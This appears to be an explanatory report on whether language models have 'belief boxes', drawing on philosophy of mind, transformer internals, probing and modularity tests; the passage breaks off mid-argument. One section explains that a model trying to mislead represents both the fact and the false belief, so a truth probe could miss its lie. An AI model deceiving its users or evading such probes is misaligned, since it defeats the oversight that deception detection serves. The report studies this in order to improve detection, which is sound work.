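# Structural and functional criteria for finding belief boxes in neural networks

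## Belief boxes and how a transformer stores information

A belief box is the set of representations that a system treats as true of the world, as opposed to those it supposes, pretends or attributes to someone else. Philosophers of mind coined the term to describe people, but it is now useful for large language models because researchers can read much of the information in a model's internal numbers without knowing whether the model treats it as true. A model that has just processed a novel represents many details about fictional people. The same numbers may also represent what the model treats as true, and it isn't obvious what would distinguish the two. Structural criteria require something separable inside the system, such as a part or a marker, while functional criteria require only a difference in how the system reasons and behaves.

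### Where the box comes from

The belief box metaphor rests on a distinction between content, which is what someone represents, and attitude, which is how they hold it. If a person believes that a is F, the content of the belief is that a is F, and the belief is true if a is in fact F (*Propositional Attitudes*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The same content can go with many attitudes. For example, a person can believe, hope, doubt, wish or imagine that birds are smart (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022, *The Science of Belief*).

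The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained attitudes such as belief and desire as relations to mental representations. On his theory, believing something and wanting it are different relations to representations with the same meaning. This leaves open what the relations are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, philosophers took the term "belief-box" from Stephen Schiffer's 1981 work as a placeholder for the answer. Psychology was supposed to fill in the details. To believe something is to have a representation of it in the belief box, which means that the representation plays the role of a belief. For instance, it serves as a premise in inference and combines with desires to produce action. Desires got their own box, and in 1987 Fodor also wrote of an "intention box".

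In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich develop the placeholder into a diagram of how the mind works. It starts with two boxes. Perception and inference put representations into the Belief Box, and systems that monitor the body supply some of the contents of the Desire Box. A practical reasoning mechanism draws on both boxes and passes its decisions to the systems that control action. Pretend play doesn't fit this picture. A child who holds a banana to her ear and says hello doesn't believe that the banana is a telephone, and Nichols and Stich see no need to say that she wants it to be one. So they add a third box, the Possible World Box, which holds representations of what the world would be like under assumptions that the person may neither believe nor desire.

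An episode of pretence starts when a premise, such as "this banana is a telephone", goes into the Possible World Box. The child's beliefs go in too, because almost nothing follows from the premise alone. Some of these beliefs contradict the premise, and Nichols and Stich suggest that a mechanism they call the UpDater removes or alters them. People already need such a mechanism to revise their beliefs when they learn something new, and in pretence the premise takes the place of the new information. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how the revising works. After the UpDater has run, the ordinary inference mechanism draws conclusions from what is left in the box.

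Their theory covers a well-known experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie. A child "fills" two toy cups with pretend juice, and the experimenter turns one of them upside down, shakes it and puts it back. When asked for the empty cup, two-year-olds point to the upended cup, although both cups have been empty throughout. The child believes that this cup is empty, because it has no juice in it, and also pretends that it is empty, because the pretend juice has spilled. The content "this cup is empty" therefore belongs in two boxes at once, so we can't tell from the content alone which box it is in.

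Nichols and Stich call the separation between the stores cognitive quarantine. Here it means blocking inferences from supposed, fictional or attributed content to what the system treats as true. They had ten college students act out scenes, including a meal in a fancy restaurant. When they asked afterwards whether anyone had ever thought the restaurant was real, all the students said no. With so few participants and only self-reports, this illustrates quarantine more than it tests it. Quarantine also doesn't block every effect of pretence and imagination. Pretenders accurately remember what they pretended, and imagining a danger can produce something very like real fear.

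On this theory, pretence and belief share a representational format and inference mechanisms. Each box in the diagram groups states with the same causal profile. Nichols and Stich say these states need not be located together in the brain, so it is debatable how much structure accepting the diagram commits someone to.

### Anna and the cup

Suppose a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue, and that the cup is really red. It is then asked either what colour Anna thinks the cup is (blue) or what colour the cup is (red). Both contents concern the same cup and have the same form, but the model should hold "the cup is red" as true and attribute "the cup is blue" to Anna.

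This task resembles the false belief task, in which a child watches someone put an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and has to predict where the person will look for it. Anna's case is easier because the text states her belief outright. An old worry about false belief tasks also applies here: a subject might pass by tracking something more superficial than a belief. For example, a model could answer the Anna question correctly by copying the colour word closest to her name.

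Porot and Mandelbaum point out that attributing a belief to somebody is itself having a belief about that person's mind, which complicates the picture of one box for the model and another for Anna. If the model has understood the text, its own belief box contains "Anna believes the cup is blue". That content includes "the cup is blue", but the model doesn't thereby believe that the cup is blue. The model might keep a separate box for Anna that contains "the cup is blue", or it might keep one box in which some entries carry the prefix "Anna believes". Nichols and Stich lean towards the first option for people, because they suspect that the Possible World Box is also used for reading other minds. The second is just as plausible for a network, and the prefix would then be a simple case of a tag, a marker attached to a content that shows how the system holds it.

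By the functional criterion, the box containing "red" is distinct from the one containing "blue" if their contents play different roles in inference and behaviour. "Red" should determine whether the cup matches a red saucer and what a visitor would see on walking in, while "blue" should determine what Anna will say and whether she will pick this cup when someone asks her for a blue one. The structural criterion also requires that something separable inside the system marks the difference. Suppose a model handles every such question correctly, but a team with full access to its internals can find no part, set of directions or tag that separates Anna's belief from the facts. The model still has two boxes by the functional criterion, but by the structural criterion it doesn't, or at least nobody has yet shown that it does.

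A long-running dispute about human belief looks similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown internal makeup who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves like any other person. Dispositionalists, who hold that the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is what matters, would credit him with beliefs whatever is in his head. Representationalists would want to know whether he has the right inner representations. The two disputes only partly match, because someone can require inner structure for a belief's content and still accept a functional criterion for the belief box. Fodor, for example, is a representationalist who requires a real inner token with the content "the cup is blue", but he holds that the token's role determines whether it is a belief or a wish.

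### What happens inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines how transformers that generate text work.

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer works out something and adds it on, so that the position carries a running total, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. If x is the vector that enters a layer at one position, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

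x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. Since layers add to the stream, what an early layer writes can survive for a much later one to read, although a layer in between may also cancel it.

Only the attention step moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads working side by side. At the current position a head computes a vector q, the query. It compares q with a key vector k at every position up to and including the current one, and converts the resulting scores into shares that sum to one. The head then collects a value vector v from each of those positions in proportion to its share:

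output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where the shares aⱼ grow with the match q · kⱼ

If nearly all of a head's attention falls on the token "red", the head in effect copies some information about "red" to the current position. The feed-forward step is a small neural network that processes each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only after the heads have copied it over. Researchers studying facts learned in training often look for them in the feed-forward step.

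Herrmann and Levinstein stress that the prediction of the next token depends solely on the last layer's vector at the last position, so all the relevant information has to reach that vector. Information also flows only forwards through the text. When the network processes the word "blue" in the first sentence of Anna's story, it has not yet reached the second, so the vector there can encode that Anna believes the answer is blue but not that she is wrong. If the question comes after the story, the vectors over the story are the same whichever question follows. The difference between answering "blue" and answering "red" therefore has to arise from what later positions retrieve from those vectors. They might use a tag on each colour, or attention might select the right colour by some other cue, with no marker on the content itself. This report calls the second mechanism "routing".

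The weights are the numbers that define all these operations. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model reads. The vectors are activations, which the network computes anew for each text. A new conversation starts from the same weights, and nothing carries over from the last one unless someone includes the earlier text in the input.

An activation vector x is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers often find that a property corresponds to a direction in that space. If v is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product v · x measures how strongly the property is present in x. A subspace is a set of directions that researchers can read or change together. For example, a model might have a colour subspace in which "red" and "blue" point in different directions. A researcher could then replace the part of x in that subspace with the corresponding part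 of an activation vector from another text, leaving the rest of x unchanged. In real models, the directions for different properties seem to overlap somewhat, so this replacement seldom affects colour alone.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations. The linear kind computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a direction and b an offset that the probe learns from examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To build a truth probe, one runs many true and false statements through the model, saves the activations, fits w and b on some of them and checks the result on the others. The model itself stays as it was. The probe never sees the text, only the activations, and Herrmann and Levinstein liken this to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Probes and similar decoding methods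 have recovered grammatical features such as number from language models, and the state of the board from a network that plays Othello.

A probe that scores well shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it or that w picks out the labelled property. If every true statement in the training set is also asserted in the text's own voice, the probe may have learnt to detect assertion instead of truth. It would take a case like Anna's to show which of the two it detects.

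### Facts in the weights, facts in the prompt and other people's beliefs

A language model can answer that Paris is the capital of France even when the prompt doesn't contain that fact, so its weights must store it in some form. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. He suggests that a neural network encodes dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. The weights are unlikely to contain a separate entry for each belief, though. A model will also answer that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which people believe without ever having considered it. Fodor limited his theory to beliefs that figure in a mental process, and anyone who wants to list a model's beliefs will need a similar limit.

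The red cup is different because no weights change when the model reads about it, and the fact is stored only in the activations. Chalmers's pairing fits this case a little less well. If the text goes on for three pages about something else, the cup's colour stays in the activations for the opening sentences, unused but available, much like a belief that a person isn't thinking about.

Anna's blue cup also enters through the prompt, but a model can store attributed beliefs in its weights too. A model trained on histories of astronomy, for example, has stored that Ptolemy believed the Sun goes round the Earth. Where a content is stored is a separate question from how the model holds it. A researcher who found that trained facts and prompt facts occupy different parts of a network would have learnt something interesting about memory, but would not yet have found a belief box.

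Even the red cup example needs a caveat, because the cup is fictional. Calling "the cup is really red" the model's own belief means that the model treats it as settled for the purposes of the exchange. Adding the single word "suppose" to the front of the sentence would turn it into a supposition.

### Why it matters which box a content is in

Chalmers argues that safety research needs to identify a system's attitudes as well as their contents. Believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal, and a method that detects only that a system is representing a war can't distinguish between them.

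Detecting deception, which motivates much of the work on probing for belief, runs into the same difficulty of separating a model's own beliefs from those it attributes to others. The plan is to compare what the model itself treats as true with what it tells people. But a model trying to mislead someone presumably represents both the fact and the false belief it means to produce. If a probe picks up the false belief and the researcher takes it for the model's own, it will match the output and the lie will go undetected. Confusing the two can also cause false alarms. If a model holds that the cup is red but correctly says Anna believes it is blue, a detector that ignores whose belief the question was about would flag the answer as a lie.

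Herrmann and Levinstein think that the usual ways of judging a language model's beliefs from behaviour alone work badly. Economists elicit people's real opinions by paying them for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear that it would care about the money. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models do little except produce text and don't plan over long stretches. That was more accurate in 2024 than it is now, because models now carry out long tasks with tools. Their other point holds up better. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a model and alter any of them to see what happens, which no one can do with a person.

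They therefore propose to look inside the network for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. They grant that many accounts of belief require no such mechanism, so their proposal does not commit them to the structural criterion. They look inside because that is where the evidence is good. Someone who accepts the functional criterion has just as much reason to do so, since the roles that "red" and "blue" play in the network's computations are easier to trace there than in its answers.

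## The functional criterion for a belief box

On the functional view, "belief box" is shorthand for a role. Saying that "the cup is red" is in a model's belief box describes what the model infers from that content, what evidence would make the model drop it, and what the model does as a result of it. This description can be true wherever the content is in the network, even if it isn't in any one place.

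### Whether anyone meant the boxes as places

The philosophers who popularised the belief box metaphor mostly meant it functionally, not spatially. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor was an early defender of the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its role in a cognitive system, whatever it is made of. Pautz also interprets the belief box functionally in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, with the details of the role still to be spelled out.

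Fodor mostly left the functional criterion unspecified. He came closest in 1992, when he and Ernest Lepore tentatively remarked that beliefs interact with desires "according to some decision theory or other" when they cause behaviour. Pautz turns this remark into a sufficient condition that doesn't mention location. If some inner sentences b and some others d typically work together to cause the actions that, according to b, will satisfy d, then the b sentences are in the belief box and the d sentences are in the desire box. A chimp that pokes a stick into a tree to get termites meets the condition because its representation of what the stick will do and its representation of getting termites together cause its arm to move.

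Nichols and Stich say that the boxes in their diagram aren't places in the brain, and that the same is true of the mechanisms. They also allow the states in one box to differ from each other systematically. However, they call the Possible World Box a separate workspace and count it as part of the mind's basic architecture, which sounds like a claim about a component. But on their account, its contents differ from beliefs only in the job they do.

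Pautz credits Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum with pointing out that a belief box need not be a single store. They argue that the metaphor was only meant to separate a representation from the thinker's relation to it, not to describe memory. They do think that minds literally store beliefs, much as computers store data, but that a mind could store them in any number of places.

### A definition to work with

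A functional definition of a belief box has to keep the content fixed and vary only how the system holds it. "The cup is red" and "Paris is the capital of France" license different inferences because they are about different things, even if the model believes both. The definition therefore can't require two contents in the same box to license the same inferences, respond to the same evidence and guide action in the same way.

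Let F(p, h) be the profile of a content p when the system holds it in way h. The profile covers the conclusions that the system draws from p and its other contents, the evidence that leads it to adopt or drop p, and the actions that p helps to produce. Then two ways of holding, h and h′, belong to the same box if

F(p, h) = F(p, h′) for every p that the system can hold in both ways

and two contents share a box if the system holds them in ways that belong to the same box. No real system will satisfy the equation exactly, so anyone who applies it has to decide which differences to ignore.

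In Anna's story, let p be "the cup is blue". If the model believed p, it would conclude that the cup doesn't match a red saucer. It would drop p on learning that the cup is red, and it would pick this cup for a user who wanted a blue one. When the model only attributes p to Anna, it concludes instead that she will call the cup blue. It keeps attributing p to her after learning the cup's real colour, unless she learns it too, and it uses p only to decide what to do about Anna. The two profiles differ in inference, updating and action, so by this definition the model has two boxes.

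The evidence part of the profile, which is easy to neglect, is central to the argument in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* against Andy Clark and David Chalmers's claim that a mind can extend beyond the body. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and they count its entries among his beliefs. Suppose page 10 says that the museum is on 53rd Street and page 20 says that a demolition crew has pulled it down. Page 10 doesn't change as a result. An ordinary believer who hears about the demolition stops believing that the museum is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte, usually without effort. The notebook entries therefore lack part of the role of belief. An external device that updated itself in step with Otto's memory could contain beliefs, so the entries aren't disqualified by being outside his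 skull.

If the story goes on to say that somebody repaints the cup green, a transformer can't change the vector over the word "red", so only later positions can reflect the update. *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* allows for this, since its condition requires only that updates happen, by any mechanism. A model would pass if it consistently answered from the newest information and also revised the consequences, such as whether the cup still matches the saucer. It should also keep treating Anna as believing the cup is blue until she sees the new paint.

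### Stich on states that fall short of belief

Stich used inferential role to distinguish beliefs from other states in 1978, well before he and Nichols drew their diagram. *Believe It or Not* (Thompson, 2016) sets out the argument. When people see depth, their visual system passes through states that represent facts about the scene and help to cause beliefs about it. Stich called these states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Gilbert Harman had counted such states as beliefs, and Stich wanted to show that they weren't.

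A person could also believe a fact d that one of these visual states represents, perhaps because somebody told her. The belief and the visual state have the same content, but the belief can lead to almost any other belief, given suitable further beliefs, while the visual state leads directly only to a few beliefs about apparent depth. She could also arrive at the belief through testimony or reasoning, whereas probably none of her beliefs leads by inference to the visual state. Stich treats this as a difference of degree, because subdoxastic states take part in some inferences.

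His other criterion is access. People can normally report their beliefs but not their subdoxastic states. Stich cautions that prompting someone may cause her to form a new belief instead of retrieving one she already had. This caution applies equally to language models, since a model asked what it was representing halfway through a text may work out an answer on the spot.

Gareth Evans similarly argued that a speaker's knowledge of grammar serves her in using her language but isn't available for any other project. Probes can recover grammatical number from language models, for example. If a network uses this information only to choose the form of the verb, the information is subdoxastic by Stich's criterion, however accurate the probe. To show that it belongs in the belief box, one would have to find that the network also uses it for another task, such as counting the people in a scene.

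When the network attributes to Anna the belief that the cup is blue, it may draw many conclusions about what she will say, which cup she will reach for and why she is surprised, but it shouldn't draw any about the cup's real colour. Unlike Stich's visual states, which have few inferential connections of any sort, an attributed belief can have as many as one of the network's own beliefs, though they lead to different conclusions. Measuring how widely the network uses a content would therefore help to pick out subdoxastic states but might fail to detect attributed beliefs at all.

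### Role functionalism and dispositionalism

The functional criterion has a stronger and a weaker form. Role functionalism requires some inner state that plays the role of belief, while dispositionalism requires only the right dispositions to behave, and perhaps to think and feel.

Role functionalists disagree about how to identify the role that defines belief. Common-sense functionalists, as Porot and Mandelbaum describe them, take it from platitudes, such as that someone who sees an elephant will believe there is one. Porot and Mandelbaum prefer psychofunctionalism, which takes it from regularities that cognitive scientists discover, as chemists discovered what gold is. For example, in an experiment by Zanna and Cooper, male students wrote essays in favour of keeping controversial speakers off campus, an unpopular view at the time. Students who had been free to refuse were more likely to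 support a ban afterwards. But those who had also taken a milk-powder pill and been told that it caused stress changed their minds as rarely as students who had been given no choice. Apparently they blamed the pill for their unease, so they had no need to rationalise what they had written. No platitude about belief predicts this result, and there is even less reason to expect platitudes to describe what a trained network does with the contents that it treats as true.

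Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known recent dispositionalist, holds that each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. A person has the belief if she fits the stereotype closely enough. For example, someone who believes that there is bourbon in the cabinet tends to go there when she wants a Manhattan, and feels disappointed if she finds only rye. Daniel Dennett holds a similar view, that a complex system has beliefs if attributing them captures patterns in its behaviour and helps others to predict it. He insists that these patterns are real but, as Porot and Mandelbaum note, his view leaves open what internal states underlie them.

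Dispositionalism works well for halfway cases. Schwitzgebel describes a mother who says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. He thinks that once we have a full list of her dispositions, it would be a mistake to keep asking which sentence is really in her belief box. He could say the same about a model that calls the cup red and then matches it with a blue saucer.

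Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dispositions leave much unexplained, starting with causes. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, a disposition to go to the cabinet produces no movement until a mental event triggers it, and the natural candidate for that event is the activation of a representation. No type of brain state corresponds neatly to a particular belief, which is a problem for a dispositionalist who says that the disposition's physical basis causes the movement. If the basis is instead psychological, it looks like a representation, and the two views no longer conflict. Denying that beliefs cause anything is also unattractive, since Schwitzgebel agrees that beliefs serve as premises in inference, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that inference is a process in which some beliefs cause others.

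Their clearest evidence concerns the form of representations. In a 1956 experiment, Bruner and colleagues found that people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and more accurate than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by saying that the second group had to process negations. A dispositionalist can add "slowly and with mistakes" to the second group's dispositional profile, but this only redescribes the result.

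Schwitzgebel's 2002 work partly answers the point about causes. He admitted he was unsure how dispositions cause anything. He was willing to identify believing with an underlying state, as long as that state and the dispositional profile occur together in every situation the laws of nature allow. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that no neural state will meet this condition.

Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, gives another dispositionalist reply, distinguishing the belief that ordinary people attribute to each other from the cognitive states that some psychologists posit. Having a belief in the ordinary sense means living in a pattern that the person attributing it identifies with taking the world to be a certain way. On this view, a card-sorting experiment could uncover real inner states without showing what belief is.

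Curry's distinction protects the everyday concept of belief, but it doesn't help much in explaining a network's mistakes. If a model hands over the wrong cup, its developers want to know which internal state led it to do so. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have the stronger argument here, although their evidence favours only inner representations with parts. They themselves deny that the believed ones need a separate place. One of their suggested tests also doesn't work well for transformers. They expect people to judge "there are eight planets" faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets", because the first is stored and the second has to be inferred. A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers however hard the question is, so a researcher would have to look instead at how deep in the network the answer emerges, or how much reasoning the model writes out first.

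Pautz defends the surface view with a thought experiment. One of our ancestors, who has no language, learns that pressing a button brings cheese when two colour chips differ and a shock when they match. She sees a red chip and a green chip and presses. On Fodor's theory, her belief box contains "the colours are distinct" and "if I press when they are distinct, I will get cheese". Then a glitch replaces "distinct" with "the same" in both sentences. The errors cancel out, so she presses as before, and her experiences and dispositions stay the same. The new sentences meet the condition about beliefs and desires causing action, so they are in her belief box, and the theory implies that she believes red and green look the same. Pautz considers this plainly false and concludes that her beliefs depend on the surface facts. A theory with stricter conditions for the box could avoid this result, but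 he thinks it would then imply that she has secretly lost her beliefs.

The argument works only if the inner sentences keep their old meanings through the glitch. Fodor was committed to this, but a functionalist who thinks that role also determines content can say that the symbols have swapped meanings and her beliefs haven't changed. A similar problem could arise with probes. Suppose further training swapped a model's directions for "same" and "different", along with everything in the network that reads them. The model would behave as before, but a probe trained before the swap would indicate that the model's beliefs had reversed, which would be incorrect by the functional criterion.

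### A lookup table with the right answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up sensible replies, which its programmers have stored for every possible exchange up to a certain length. The machine could say that the cup is red, that Anna thinks it is blue, and that she will be surprised when she looks again. It behaves as if it had two boxes, but it seems to have no beliefs, let alone two ways of holding a content.

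Role functionalists can reply that no state of the machine plays the role of belief, because each answer is a separate entry. If someone overwrites the answer to "What colour is the cup?", the machine will still say that the cup matches the red saucer. In a system that believes that the cup is red, one state contributes to both answers, so changing it should affect both. This reply goes beyond the behavioural profile by requiring inner causes, but it doesn't require a separate compartment or tag for beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that some networks have no distinct inner state for each belief would threaten it more directly.

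Dispositionalists can't appeal to the missing inner state, but they could either accept that the machine has beliefs or point to parts of the profile that it lacks. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include dispositions to feel and to think as well as to act, and a table presumably neither feels nor thinks. But if fitting the stereotype requires feelings, a language model may fail for the same reason, and dispositionalism will then be of little help in studying the model's belief boxes.

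As a practical worry about language models, the full table can be set aside because of its size. With k possible questions and conversations of up to n questions, it needs

k + k² + … + kⁿ

entries. For 1,000 questions and conversations of ten, that is about 10³⁰, far more than any network has weights. Good performance on a wide range of new questions is therefore strong evidence against a table. A small test is another matter. A model that has read thousands of false belief stories could have memorised enough of the pattern to pass a standard task. It would be more informative to ask about the saucer, the visitor and the new coat of paint, ideally in combinations that no story has used before.

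### Too many boxes

If every difference in functional profile required a separate box, there would be far too many boxes. A belief that someone can barely recall has a different profile from one she uses every day, but few people would call them different attitudes.

The dispute about "alief" shows how hard it is to distinguish beliefs from other mental states. Tamar Gendler introduced the term for cases in which people act against what they sincerely say they believe. For example, a hiker trembles on a transparent but sturdy ledge over the Grand Canyon while saying he isn't afraid, and people who believe in racial equality associate black faces with negative traits in psychological tests. Gendler attributes such reactions to aliefs, automatic states that combine a representation with a feeling and an impulse to act. On her account, beliefs change in response to evidence, while aliefs change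 in response to habit. Neil Van Leeuwen has similarly argued that religious credence is a different attitude from ordinary factual belief.

Thompson objects that the reasons for adding alief would equally justify adding many other states. He thinks the existing categories can cover these cases. The egalitarian in the psychological test might accept that the races are equal while implicitly believing otherwise, or a subdoxastic state might drive the reaction. The difference in role between alief and belief is also less sharp than Gendler suggests. Schwitzgebel points out that habits respond substantially to evidence, and that what people avow often doesn't.

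Thompson would admit a new category only if it is clearly distinct from its rivals and explains enough to be worth having. Nichols and Stich imply a similar restriction when they require the states in a box to share an important cluster of causal properties. The definition of a shared box therefore needs a threshold, and differences should justify a new box only if they recur across many contents and affect inference, responses to evidence and action together. A difference in ease of recall isn't enough, because a forgotten belief plays its usual role as soon as it comes to mind.

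Attributed beliefs test this threshold. If Ben thinks that the cup is green, "green" predicts what Ben will do but not what Anna will do. Strictly, the profiles differ, so a novel with forty characters would need forty boxes. It is simpler to say that the model has one way of holding attributed contents, with a place for the believer's name. The profile then has the same form for Anna and Ben. The model's own belief doesn't fit this form, because it determines what the model says about the cup itself. This way of counting is reasonable, but the threshold still involves judgement, and two researchers could agree about every inference a model makes and disagree about how many boxes it has.

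### Beliefs that never meet

Inferential isolation can also occur between two beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton was parallel to a nearby railway, and also that one ran north to south and the other east to west, without having put these beliefs together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain such cases by fragmentation, the idea that the mind keeps beliefs in several stores, each of which can guide behaviour independently of the rest. Dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker also accept fragmentation, but they don't think of the fragments as stores.

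Fragmentation complicates the verdict on Otto's notebook. If Lewis could have inconsistent beliefs, then perhaps Otto believes what is written on both page 10 and page 20. *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* rejects this reply because it would make this sort of irrationality extremely common without explaining anything. That is a fair point about notebooks, but the essay requires integration only "to some degree or other", so it can't treat every failure to update as proof that a state isn't a belief.

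A better test is whether someone has to give up a belief when they consider the isolated contents together. Once Lewis thinks about the street and the railway at the same time, he has to give up one of his beliefs. A reader can think about Anna's blue cup and the real red cup at the same time without giving up anything, because the contents conflict only if the reader holds both as true. The functionalist can therefore distinguish fragmentation from a difference of attitude. Fragmented beliefs have the same role but aren't considered together, whereas a reader's own belief and one they attribute to someone else have different roles even when considered together.

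Suppose a model says that the cup is red when asked in English and blue when asked in French. It might have two poorly connected beliefs, or it might be answering the French question from Anna's point of view. Showing it both answers would help to decide. If it treats them as a contradiction and corrects one, its beliefs are more likely to be fragmented. If it says that "blue" was Anna's opinion, it may have treated "blue" as her belief and not its own all along, although it could also have made up that explanation afterwards. The researcher would then need to check whether "blue" had affected the model's other conclusions about the cup in French, which is the kind of influence that leakage measurements are meant to detect.

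## The structural criterion and the argument from distributed storage

A network could meet the structural criterion in one sense of "separable" and fail it in another. A much-debated argument from 1990 holds that some neural networks have no separable beliefs. That argument concerns individual beliefs, though, and a belief box is a whole class of them.

### Four grades of separability

The most demanding reading requires a separate component, which a model would have if some attention heads or neurons handled what characters believe and others handled the facts. Disabling the heads or neurons for characters' beliefs would leave the model unable to output what colour Anna thinks the cup is, although it could still output that the cup is red.

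A separate subspace is a weaker requirement. The same heads and neurons carry both contents, but the model writes the real colour in one set of directions and Anna's colour in another. Late in the story, the vector at some position might be

x = r + a + everything else

where r lies in the subspace for real colours and a in the subspace for Anna's. A researcher could replace a and leave r as it was.

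If the model uses tags, it needs only one colour subspace. The vector over "blue" is then roughly the code for blue plus a marker for "Anna thinks", and the vector over "red" is roughly the code for red plus a marker for "fact". If someone other than Anna had the belief about blue, only the marker would change.

Routing does not need the marker. When the model answers a question about Anna, it attends to "blue", perhaps because that word follows her name, and when it answers a question about the cup, it attends to "red". Nothing in the stored vectors indicates what attitude the model takes toward either colour.

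A tag should count as structure because a researcher could in principle read it, move it from one content to another and see whether the model's answers change. It doesn't provide a separate store like Nichols and Stich's workspace. Later layers also have to use the tag. If none does, the tag may help a researcher sort the contents but has no effect on the model.

Routing is a harder case because something in the model has to direct attention to one word or the other, so there is always some internal difference. If any internal difference were enough, the structural criterion would exclude nothing, since a network can't treat two contents differently without one. A reasonable requirement is that the same machinery selects the content across many stories. If the same attention heads find the right content for Anna, Ben and Ptolemy, they count as structure, although they are part of the processing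 rather than the storage. If the model instead uses a different cue for each type of sentence, the contents differ only in their roles.

### Two general tests

Two older ideas about complex systems help make "separable" more exact. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagines a building whose outer walls block all heat. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, temperatures even out within each room in hours and across the building in days. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. In a table that lists the cubicles room by room, the large values of rᵢⱼ form blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below a small number ε.

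Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe how temperatures change over the long run. For a network, the cubicles could be neurons or directions in activation space, and rᵢⱼ could measure how much a change in one alters another in later layers. A belief box would then be a block in the table, and the small values outside it would allow for weak interaction with the rest of the network.

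However, a model should let its own beliefs influence the ones it attributes. If the story doesn't mention what Anna thinks about Paris, the model should guess that she also believes it is the capital of France. Nichols and Stich allow a similar influence when they put a child's beliefs into the Possible World Box. The beliefs the model attributes to Anna should have almost no influence on its own, except where her opinion is evidence about the facts. A good model might therefore fail Simon's test because of connections it needs. The test is fairer if researchers apply it after the model has worked out who believes what. It also suits components and subspaces better than tags, since tagged contents share their colour directions.

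The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposes a test that doesn't require a full table of influences. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), he defines two parts of a mental process as modules if and only if it is possible to change each without changing the other. The evidence he looks for is a pair of factors, F and G, such that

F changes part A and leaves B as it was

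G changes part B and leaves A as it was

In a detection task, for example, the stimulus might affect only what an observer senses, and the rewards might affect only how she decides what to report. Neither factor should affect the part that the other factor affects, whatever the other factor's level, unless there is a good reason to expect an exception.

Suppose F is the cup's real colour in the story and G is the colour Anna believes it to be. Any competent model will pass a test of separate modifiability, because changing the cup to green in the story changes the model's answer about the cup but not its answer about Anna's belief. Sternberg treats separate modifiability as evidence that two parts are functionally distinct, and passing this test is evidence of functional distinctness. To test the structural criterion, F and G must be changes to the model's activations or weights. One internal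 change should alter the model's answer about the cup without altering its answer about Anna's belief, and another should do the reverse.

Asking separately about the cup and about Anna also avoids most of the difficulty of interpreting a combined answer. Whether Anna will be surprised when she next sees the cup depends on both colours, so the answer to that question is what Sternberg calls a composite measure. To interpret such a measure, a researcher usually also needs a rule for how the parts combine, such as that their contributions to reaction time add up. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, warns that even if the effects of two factors on one composite measure do add up, this doesn't show whether there is more than one module.

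A model with tags would pass a different version of Sternberg's test. A researcher could change the colour without changing the tag, and vice versa. The separately modifiable parts would be content and attitude, whereas in a model with separate components they would be the two boxes.

### Propositional modularity

The 1990 argument comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Stich later drew the box diagram with Nichols. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units, and eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs, like witches or phlogiston, don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if a certain kind of network is the right account of human memory, then people have no beliefs. They take no position on whether it is.

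The argument starts from propositional modularity, a set of three assumptions about beliefs that are attributed to common sense. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, which means roughly that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. The second is that they are semantically interpretable, so that each is the belief that something in particular is so. The third is that they help cause other attitudes and, in the end, behaviour.

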